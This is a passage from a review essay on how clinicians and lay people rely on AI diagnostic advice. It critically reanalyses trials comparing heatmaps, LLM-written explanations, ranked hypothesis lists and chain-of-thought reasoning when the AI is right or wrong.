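In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI system. When the advice was right about everyday cases, correct diagnoses rose by 13.2 percentage points and confidence by 12.7. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, but confidence still rose by 5.7. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often doctors changed their diagnoses would have shown this mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

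Researchers can test trust in a similar way, by asking clinicians to rate it for each case and comparing the ratings with whether the AI was right. Rosenbacke did this with the melanoma data, comparing cases where clinicians rated their trust above 8 out of 10 with those where they rated it below 4.

| Clinicians who switched to the AI's answer | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right and they were wrong | 85.7% | 15.8% |
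| When the AI was wrong and they were right | 90.9% | 5.7% |

Clinicians' trust was closely related to whether they followed the AI's advice, but they followed wrong advice about as readily as correct advice. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures for wrong advice probably come from a few dozen cases at most, and accepting the AI's answer may have led clinicians to report high trust.

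Good calibration is also not enough. A doctor who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence about every patient is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help anyone decide which patients need a second look.

### What short studies can show about long use

Most of this evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written cases or stored images instead of patients in their care. The advantage of these studies is that researchers know the right answers, can present the same case with and without an explanation, and can decide how often the AI is wrong. A vignette study can show that an explanation can mislead doctors, and which of two explanations misleads them more. It is much less informative about how often doctors would be misled after six months of using the AI on a ward.

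One reason is that participants seldom find out whether the AI was right. Mrs Novak's doctor, by contrast, will usually learn within days what was wrong with her, and will hear from colleagues about other alerts. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues point out that reliance develops through repeated use, whereas most of the studies they reviewed tested a prototype at one point in time.

Errors are also far more common in many experiments than they would be in a system fit for clinical use. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring an automated system missed more of its failures when it had been consistently reliable. Doctors who see a mistake only once a month may therefore be less alert than participants who see one every few minutes. But those doctors may also have learned which patients the system handles badly, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

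The method can also change the behaviour it measures. To calculate a correction rate or a weight of advice, researchers must ask clinicians for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which can reduce over-reliance. On a ward, the alert often arrives before the doctor has formed an opinion, so vignette studies may make clinicians look more independent than they are in practice.

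Long use may also change clinicians' skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. But if doctors do lose skill, a resistance rate measured in their first week with a system will overstate their resistance a year later.

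To study real use, researchers could ask doctors for a provisional diagnosis for a random sample of patients before showing them the AI's output, then compare both with the final diagnosis. But the final diagnosis is not always reliable. A patient who recovers on antibiotics may never have had pneumonia, but if the doctor and the AI both diagnosed it, the record will probably show it.

Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measured only immediate reactions. Participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such a system in their clinics at the end than at the start (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3), although the system had reduced their average error by more than a third. Three sessions were too few to show whether months of use would have changed their minds.

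## What clinicians do when a convincing explanation is wrong

Even a short experiment can show whether clinicians notice, while making a decision, that a convincing explanation supports the wrong answer. Suppose Mrs Novak has a clot in her lung and the narrative about inhaled vomit is wrong. She did vomit, and she has a cough, a fever and fast breathing, so a doctor who checked these facts against her notes would find no mistake. Wrong diagnoses can easily come with explanations like this, because many findings fit several diseases.

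### Heatmaps and written reasons

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* with 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease had caused it. They had advice from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps, and the biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the chest X-ray irrelevant to the disease.

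Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. Advice from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. That last difference, about two points, could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps showed that the biased model's predictions depended on the wrong part of the image, which should have helped clinicians reject them, but most of the harm remained.

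*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. An AI system suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. Each participant judged four sets of 20 X-rays. One set had suggestions alone, and the others added a heatmap, a written explanation or both. The system was right 70% of the time. It had learned to write explanations from radiologists' reports, so its explanations also expressed certainty and doubt the way radiologists do.

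Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four sets. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, regardless of the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can come with mostly correct statements about the image. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs but gave a highly rated explanation, and participants agreed with it more often than when they saw no explanation. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and gave a poor explanation, which helped participants notice the mistake. Across the experiment, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a relatively accurate written explanation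 than when it came with none.

More accurate explanations are not necessarily safer. If a developer improves the explanations but not the diagnoses, clinicians will see fewer of the errors that could have warned them a diagnosis was wrong.

Participants did not seem to recognise the problem. They rated written explanations above heatmaps on all five qualities the researchers asked about. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model made both sets of predictions.

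Kayser and colleagues recommend combining text with heatmaps. The combination worked best when explanations were good for right answers and poor for wrong ones, raising accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. But a doctor cannot know in advance whether the quality of an explanation matches the quality of the advice. When it did not, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, although that result was not quite significant. The combination also took participants about seven seconds longer per X-ray than a suggestion without an explanation.

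### Explanations written for lay people

The largest recent experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared doctors with the general public. It included 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint. The preprint's two main results for lay people match those in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the published article.

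The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of advice. All four included the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and three added an explanation: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by an LLM. Some people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice first.

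Among those who answered before seeing the advice, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% after they saw it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind.

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Diagnosis and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
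| Diagnosis and LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if they made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge whether it was right. LLM explanations did not differ significantly from a bare diagnosis in either of the first two columns alone, but the gap between those columns was significantly wider with LLM explanations, by 11.3 points (p = 0.03).

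LLM explanations still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If the rates in the table stayed the same, these explanations would lead to better results than a diagnosis alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Always copying the AI's answer would have given 83% accuracy, higher than any group's average. Over-reliance caused some errors, but relying on the AI less in every case would have caused more.

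Missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole, however, so the type of error matters as well as overall accuracy. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so the AI mostly reduced false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

A separate program made the diagnoses, and the LLM, OpenAI's older GPT-4V, justified them whether they were right or wrong. In one case the program misdiagnosed an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the LLM wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". An irregular shape is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have one too. The researchers say the LLM rarely invented signs in its explanations but often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

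Dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was wrong, high-quality LLM explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by 12 points more than high-quality heatmaps did. When the AI was right, even poor LLM explanations were more persuasive than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images. These results resemble those of Kayser and colleagues.

Advice raised lay people's confidence by only about 1.5 points on average. But when the AI was wrong, confidence was a worse guide to accuracy among people who saw LLM explanations than among those who saw other kinds of advice. That makes the errors harder to catch, because someone who is sure a mole is harmless has less reason to show it to a doctor.

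### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They had to name up to three ranked diagnoses from a photograph alone. Most photographs showed eczema, a rash called pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed whichever explanation they saw, improving by between zero and about two points. In an MIT news story, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians "caught AI errors".

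That goes beyond the evidence. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The eight combinations of explanation and order had only about 20 physicians each, and each physician saw two or three wrong diagnoses. At 11.5% accuracy, each group would have got about six of these cases right without advice. Even if wrong advice had halved that number, the experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

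Accuracy also misses some cases of over-reliance. Suppose a physician looks at a photograph of pityriasis rosea and first writes "eczema". The AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease, the LLM gives persuasive reasons, and the physician changes the answer to "Lyme disease". The physician has followed wrong advice, but accuracy stays the same because the first answer was also wrong. This could not happen to the lay people, who had only two options, so rejecting wrong advice meant giving the right answer.

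To find out whether physicians resisted, someone would have to count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues say they will share their data with other researchers, so this should be possible.

With AI help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in 79%. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere among their three in about 60% of cases, up from 16%. Many physicians seem to have kept their own diagnosis first and put the AI's below it. This would protect their first choice from bad advice, but it also led them to rank many correct diagnoses too low. On this task, the trust gap among physicians came mostly from trusting the AI too little.

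LLM explanations helped the physicians least, raising first-choice accuracy by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a diagnosis alone. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that physicians are better off without explanations.

LLM explanations raised physicians' confidence the most, by 3.5 points, although they improved accuracy the least. But confidence was also more closely correlated with accuracy when physicians saw LLM explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM and therefore thought harder. That is possible, but the experiment did not measure how hard they thought, and the correlation comes from a small group.

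### What the medical students add

Because the lay people and the physicians had different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants who gave right answers only when the AI was right "deferential". After adjusting for other differences between the groups, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also 7.3 percentage points higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

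Physicians and students did the same task with the same AI, so differences in task or AI cannot explain why physicians were more likely to get at least one case right when the AI was wrong. But this does not show that the AI influenced physicians less, because knowing more dermatology would produce the same result.

A physician who ignored the AI could still count as deferential. If physicians are right 11.5% of the time, the chance of getting two cases wrong is 0.885 × 0.885, or about 78%. For three cases it is 69%. So if the cases where the AI failed were about as hard as the others, roughly three quarters of physicians would have been labeled deferential without following any advice. The label works better for lay people, since only about 9% of those who ignored the AI would get both cases wrong.

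This weakens another of the study's conclusions, that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. Deferential physicians did have much lower accuracy before they saw any advice. But people who know little dermatology will seldom get a case right when the AI fails, so they count as deferential under the study's definition whether or not the AI influenced them. The conclusion may still be true, and it would fit the research on novices that Miller cites.

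In the preprint, participants with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years, but participants with five to ten years, or with more than 20, did not clearly differ from the one-to-three-year group. This pattern is less regular than Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

### Seeing the AI's answer first

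People were randomly assigned to give their first answer with or without the AI's advice, so this part of the experiment can in principle show cause and effect. Those who started without the advice then saw it and answered again, while those who started with it answered again after it had disappeared from the screen.

Final accuracy was about the same in both conditions, for both lay people and physicians. The accuracy of those who saw the advice first hardly changed when they reconsidered without it. The advice may have fixed their view of the image, or they may simply have seen no reason to change their minds.

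Xu and colleagues report that seeing the advice first made people more deferential. Among physicians given LLM explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, the largest increase for any kind of explanation. Columbia DBMI's article calls this "particularly strong deference" and a weak point in physicians' resilience.

The evidence for this is weak. After adjustment for other differences between participants, the increase was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.15). There was almost no increase with a bare diagnosis, but the study was too small to show that LLM explanations differ from other advice in this respect. As before, the measure is also flawed because it counts physicians as deferential when they may simply not know the answer. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was also not significant after adjustment.

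In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues reported that veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether the advice was right or wrong. Asking for an answer first may therefore reduce over-reliance but also lead people to ignore more good advice, much as hiding the answer did in the house price experiment.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This seems reasonable for an unhurried decision, since committing first did not lower final accuracy in their experiment.

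### Physicians who had trained in using AI

Physicians may follow bad advice because nobody has taught them how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of whether wrong LLM advice harms the diagnoses of physicians who have had such training. According to Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, participants had to be doctors registered in Pakistan who had completed structured training in using ChatGPT or a similar model.

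According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which about 70% of them did. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

AI-Rx, a newsletter, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. The newsletter puts the difference at 14 points, although these averages differ by 11.6, presumably because the researchers adjusted for other factors. The first-choice diagnosis was also right less often with flawed advice, by 18.3 points.

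The average over all six cases understates the effect of a single error, because only three of the cases contained errors. If the flawed advice did not affect results in the other three, the gap in the cases with errors would be about 23 points, and larger among physicians who consulted the advice.

The newsletter attributes the lower scores to "AI exposure", but both groups in the trial had access to AI. One group received correct advice, the other received wrong advice, and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from correct advice raising scores, and it is unclear how much wrong advice lowered them.

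The trial does not show that training is useless, because every physician had received it and untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the trained physicians still made errors, even though they were free to ignore the AI's advice. Hospitals should not expect too much from a training course as their main protection against wrong AI advice.

### Why the results differ

In four comparisons, researchers measured people's accuracy both without AI and after wrong advice:

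| Participants | Accuracy alone | Change after wrong advice | Change after wrong advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73% | −11 points | −9 points |
| Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | 70% | −15 points | −21 points (LLM explanation) |
| Physicians judging ear infections (Rosenbacke) | 45% | −13 points | −20 points |
| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | 12% | No clear change | No clear change |

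The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because Rosenbacke's covers only the children the AI was wrong about, while the others cover a wider set of cases. Still, all three groups that started with substantial accuracy became less accurate, and two of them were clinicians. The only group that seemed to resist had almost no accuracy to lose. In Chanda and colleagues' first melanoma study, clinicians who were initially right also switched to the AI's wrong answer 44% of the time.

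Low unaided accuracy is therefore the simplest explanation for the physicians' apparent resistance in the study by Xu and colleagues. It is an after-the-fact explanation, because none of these studies varied case difficulty to test it. Researchers could test it by showing the same physicians some skin conditions they usually recognise and others they usually miss, with equally persuasive wrong advice about both.

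Expertise probably offers some protection as well. Xu and colleagues propose that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the study recorded participants' answers, not their thoughts, and researchers can't assign expertise at random. A 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues provides better evidence. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

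How often the AI makes mistakes may also matter, since people tend to miss rare failures. The AI was wrong on 17% of the images shown to lay people in Xu and colleagues' study, 30% of the X-rays in Kayser and colleagues' study, and half the cases in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial. But each study kept its error rate roughly constant, and the studies differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the error rate.

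In an earlier experiment, as Xu and colleagues describe it, Matthew Groh and colleagues gave primary care physicians advice on skin disease from an AI system that was either 84% or 47% accurate. The more accurate system narrowed the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, while the less accurate one widened it. An unreliable system may therefore do the most harm to patients whom doctors already diagnose less accurately. The experiment does not show whether physicians become more suspicious of a system after seeing it fail.

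Several of these experiments used LLMs that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may also give more convincing explanations for their wrong answers. If the pattern that Kayser and colleagues found holds, clinicians would find these mistakes harder to notice than poorly explained ones. This conjecture would be worth testing with current models.

Whether doctors can check an explanation probably matters as well, although the evidence is indirect. Kayser and colleagues varied the kind of explanation and found that wrong advice misled people less when they had a heatmap as well as text. The heatmap may have helped by giving them a place on the X-ray to compare with the written claim. But text and heatmaps also differ in how fluent and familiar they seem, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of checking. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians still followed biased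 models when the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant areas, so being able to check an explanation is not enough.

None of the participants could examine a real patient or order a test. Mrs Novak's doctor can do both. That could make doctors on a ward safer than the participants, but only if the explanation leaves them with enough doubt to check. A list of possible diagnoses may leave more doubt than a single story. Spitzer and colleagues tested a related comparison in a radiology trial, between such a list and step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

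## Lists of hypotheses compared with step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported the trial in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI scans. The quiz is normally multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type in their own diagnosis.

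The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, including its mistakes. Of these three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short reason for each, and one saw a chain-of-thought explanation. Supporters of abductive explanation would expect the list to do best, since it resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors learn to make and shows them alternatives.

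### One patient in three formats

A 59-year-old woman had four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, more masses in her liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormally dense areas in her spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her pain and obtain tissue for a diagnosis. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

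- The bare diagnosis mostly repeated the case. It concluded that she had a cancer that had spread, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma.
- The list named metastatic carcinoma (another kind of cancer that has spread), lymphoma, an inflammation that mimics a tumour, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. It said the first fitted best because cancers often spread to the liver, lymph nodes and spine. It gave a reason against each of the others, such as that inflammation in the eye socket would not explain the masses in the liver.
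- The chain-of-thought explanation diagnosed melanoma of the eye. It argued that years of blindness suggested an old disease of the eye itself, which had since spread.

None of the five hypotheses on the list was melanoma. The list described the eye as another place the cancer might have spread, and none of its reasons mentioned the blindness. The chain-of-thought explanation was better here because it cited the blindness as a sign that the cancer had started in the eye.

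The explanation also contained a bad step. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation" it cited the removal of the eye, but the surgeons had removed the eye to find out what was wrong, and the case description didn't include the result. A radiologist who checked every step should have objected to this one, even though the diagnosis was right. The explanation also gave its diagnosis in the first sentence and its reasons afterwards, so it reads more like a defence of the diagnosis than the reasoning that led to it.

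### What the radiologists did with the advice

| | No AI | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases in which the AI's first answer was right | – | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | – | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when it was right | – | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
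| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(Where there are two percentages, one is for cases in which the AI's reasons were correct and the other for cases in which they were not.)

With chain-of-thought explanations, radiologists got about two and a half more cases right out of 20 than they did without AI. They also scored 9.7 points higher than the group given the list and 7.2 points higher than the group given the bare diagnosis. Those two groups' gains over working without AI could easily be due to chance. All three groups with AI rated its advice about equally helpful, so a hospital that relied only on its radiologists' opinions would have had no reason to prefer one format.

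Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the AI is right, but two of their own results count against this. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them reject wrong advice. And when the AI's diagnosis was right but its reasons were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed it in 94% of cases, compared with 91% when the reasons were also right. If they had been checking the reasoning, faulty reasons should have made them less likely to follow the AI.

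LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, says that short answers and lists without elaboration can create misplaced confidence. The trial offers some support for the claim about lists, although the lists it tested did include reasons, and no support for the claim about short answers.

Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group often replaced the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. The AI alone got 16 of the 20 cases right and was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so this group must have averaged fewer than 16 correct answers. They followed the AI in at least 91% of the cases it got right, which gave them at least 14.5 correct answers on average and leaves fewer than 1.5 for the four cases it got wrong. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in about 2.8 of those four cases, so at least nearly half of these rejections led to a different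 wrong diagnosis.

The high figures for the list are also hard to interpret, because "followed" means only that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the AI. Nobody asked the radiologists for a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so someone who would have written "metastatic carcinoma" for the woman with the painful eye anyway would count as having followed the list. The AI's mistakes also came from different sets of cases, seven with the list and four with chain-of-thought. If the list's mistakes were more tempting, radiologists would have made them more often whatever the format. The researchers have published their data, so somebody could use the answers of the group without AI to check how tempting each mistake was.

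*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without advice from an LLM. Physicians who were wrong on their own adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. These rates cannot be calculated for lists or chain-of-thought explanations from Spitzer and colleagues' trial.

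### Whether the format made the difference

GPT-4's first answer was correct in 16 cases when it wrote chain-of-thought explanations and in 13 when it wrote lists. This 15-point gap is wider than the 9.7-point gap between the two groups of radiologists. The whole difference between the groups could therefore have arisen even if both relied equally on the AI's first answer.

In three more cases, however, the right diagnosis was second on the list. A radiologist who read the list therefore had the right answer on the screen in 16 cases, as often as one who read a chain-of-thought explanation. But to benefit in those three cases, they had to prefer the AI's second choice to its first. (The bottom three places never held the right diagnosis in any of the 20 cases.)

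Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the AI's accuracy in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to adjust for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a right answer were still about 2.8 times as high with chain-of-thought as with the list. But the adjustment may not have removed the effect of the AI's first answer being right more often in one format. Unless they state otherwise, the researchers count a list as correct when any of its five diagnoses is right. The two formats were equally accurate by that standard, so adjusting for it would not have removed the gap in first answers. The result would be good evidence if the adjustment used the AI's first answer instead.

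They also looked only at cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats, or wrong in all three. Here the advantage of chain-of-thought disappeared:

| Advice | Radiologists' accuracy in these cases |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Bare diagnosis | 89.6% |
| List of five | 95.8% |
| Chain-of-thought | 94.0% |

This result is too limited a test to count as a refutation. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the AI was almost certainly right in all of them. The list group usually followed wrong advice, so it could hardly have reached 95.8% if the AI had been wrong in even one case. The result therefore suggests that lists work as well as chain-of-thought when the AI is right, but it doesn't show which format is safer when the AI is wrong.

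Another analysis adjusted for the radiologists' background, such as their experience and IT skills, and put chain-of-thought 15.1 points above no AI. According to the article's text, chain-of-thought led the list by only 3.9 points, which was not significant. This is probably a wording error, and 3.9 is the list's lead over no AI. Otherwise, the list would be 11.2 points above no AI, compared with 2.5 before adjustment. If so, chain-of-thought led the list by about 11 points, and the main result holds.

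When the researchers adjusted for the length of the AI's text, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the gain from chain-of-thought over no AI shrank to 4.6 points, and the list was 4.8 points worse than no AI. These figures are hard to interpret because the adjustment cannot easily separate the effect of length from that of format. The group without AI had no text to read, and the lists and chain-of-thought explanations were both about three times as long as the bare diagnoses.

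Even if all the adjustments were sound, the trial's results would apply only to three sets of 20 texts. GPT-4 would have written somewhat different ones on another day, and three more correct first answers on the lists would have removed the gap in accuracy. The groups were also small, and none of the radiologists first did any cases without AI, so the chain-of-thought group may have been better at diagnosis to begin with. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule this out.

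GPT-4 is also an old model. The article dates the trial to November and December 2025, but a preprint (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) reported the same main figures that March, so the trial must have taken place earlier. Many newer models reason before they answer, whatever format the user asks for, so asking them for a list may not reduce their accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may suit more accurate models.

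### How a list might narrow a doctor's thinking

If the list really did make radiologists worse at rejecting wrong advice, Spitzer and colleagues think it was because a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility. They rely on a psychology experiment about cars that won't start, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, first published in 1978). A fault tree is a branching diagram of what can go wrong with a system.

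The same three psychologists described the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). One group of students saw a tree with six branches for specific kinds of fault, such as battery or ignition problems, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many out of every 100 failures each branch caused, and gave "other" 7.8 on average. A second group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those faults now belonged under "other", so the estimate for that branch should have risen to 46.8, but it only doubled. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

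Doctors make a similar mistake. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports that physicians given short descriptions of patients tended to discount possibilities that the question did not spell out. Knowledge seems to help a little. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened fault tree, but they still did not fully allow for what was missing.

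This is good evidence that people forget what a list leaves out, but much weaker evidence that they would do better with a chain-of-thought explanation, which leaves out every diagnosis except one. The obvious remedy for a shortened fault tree is to put the branches back, which would mean a longer list. Spitzer and colleagues argue instead that five options create a stronger illusion of completeness than fewer would, but Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a tree had only small effects. Spitzer and colleagues also say that a single line of reasoning leaves doctors free to think of alternatives once they notice an inconsistency. That is possible, but the trial did not record what the radiologists considered.

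The theory also fits only some of the mistakes. The list's first answer was wrong in seven cases. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in four of them, but in the other three it was second, so a radiologist who believed the list was complete could still have chosen it. A simpler explanation for why radiologists so often gave the first answer when it was wrong is that they treated it as a recommendation and the other four as weaker alternatives. The reasons given in the list would have encouraged this, since in the eye case they supported the first hypothesis and counted against all the others.

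### A trial in which lists helped

Google researchers got a more encouraging result with AMIE, a model they had adapted for medical diagnosis. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 experienced general internal medicine physicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the conferences that Richard Cabot started. Two physicians worked on each case, and each first listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet searches and other ordinary resources, while the other could also question AMIE. The researchers suggested that physicians start by asking AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

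| | Clinicians before help | Clinicians after searching | Clinicians after using AMIE | AMIE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | 33.6% | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Right diagnosis first on the list | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% |

Clinicians added the right diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it when they used AMIE, compared with 37 when they used search. With either kind of help, they rarely dropped a right diagnosis and spent about seven minutes revising each list.

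The second row of the table is much less impressive, because clinicians put the right diagnosis first hardly more often with AMIE than with a search engine. This makes the two trials easier to reconcile. Spitzer and colleagues asked for a single diagnosis, and both trials found that a list gave little or no help with choosing one. McDuff and colleagues found that a list helped clinicians include the right diagnosis in their own lists, but those lists also grew, from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6 with AMIE and 6.9 with searching, and a longer list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis.

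Which result matters more depends on what the doctor can do next. A right diagnosis listed second doesn't help a radiologist who has to type one answer. It would help Mrs Novak's doctor a great deal, because a clot listed second is a reason to order a scan.

The clinicians in the two trials also made opposite mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists seemed to follow lists too readily, while McDuff and colleagues report that their clinicians tended to stick to their original ideas, which is one reason they did less well than AMIE alone. McDuff and colleagues suspect that asking clinicians for a list first may have made this worse, which would be the usual drawback of cognitive forcing. The two trials can't show that the order of the steps was responsible, because they differed in too many other ways, including the model, the cases and the chance to ask questions.

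Lists may also help some readers more than others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports a radiology study in which LLM-written lists were most useful for challenging cases, with limited benefit in routine ones. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial were mostly experienced, and eight of their 20 cases were rated easiest, so the trial may not have been well suited to detecting a benefit.

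Doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews research on medical second opinions from LLMs, describes a 2026 trial with a similar result. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone. According to the review, LLMs improve clinicians' diagnoses on average, but the effect varies in size and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

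### What the comparison means for hypotheses and narratives

Spitzer and colleagues' trial tested only part of abduction. In Peirce's account, a hypothesis is something to test, but the radiologists had to pick one from a list without being able to order a blood test, request another scan or ask the patient a question. This is closer to Harman's inference to the best explanation. His critics object that the best explanation available may only be the best of a bad lot, and the objection applies to this trial because none of the five hypotheses was right in four of the 20 cases.

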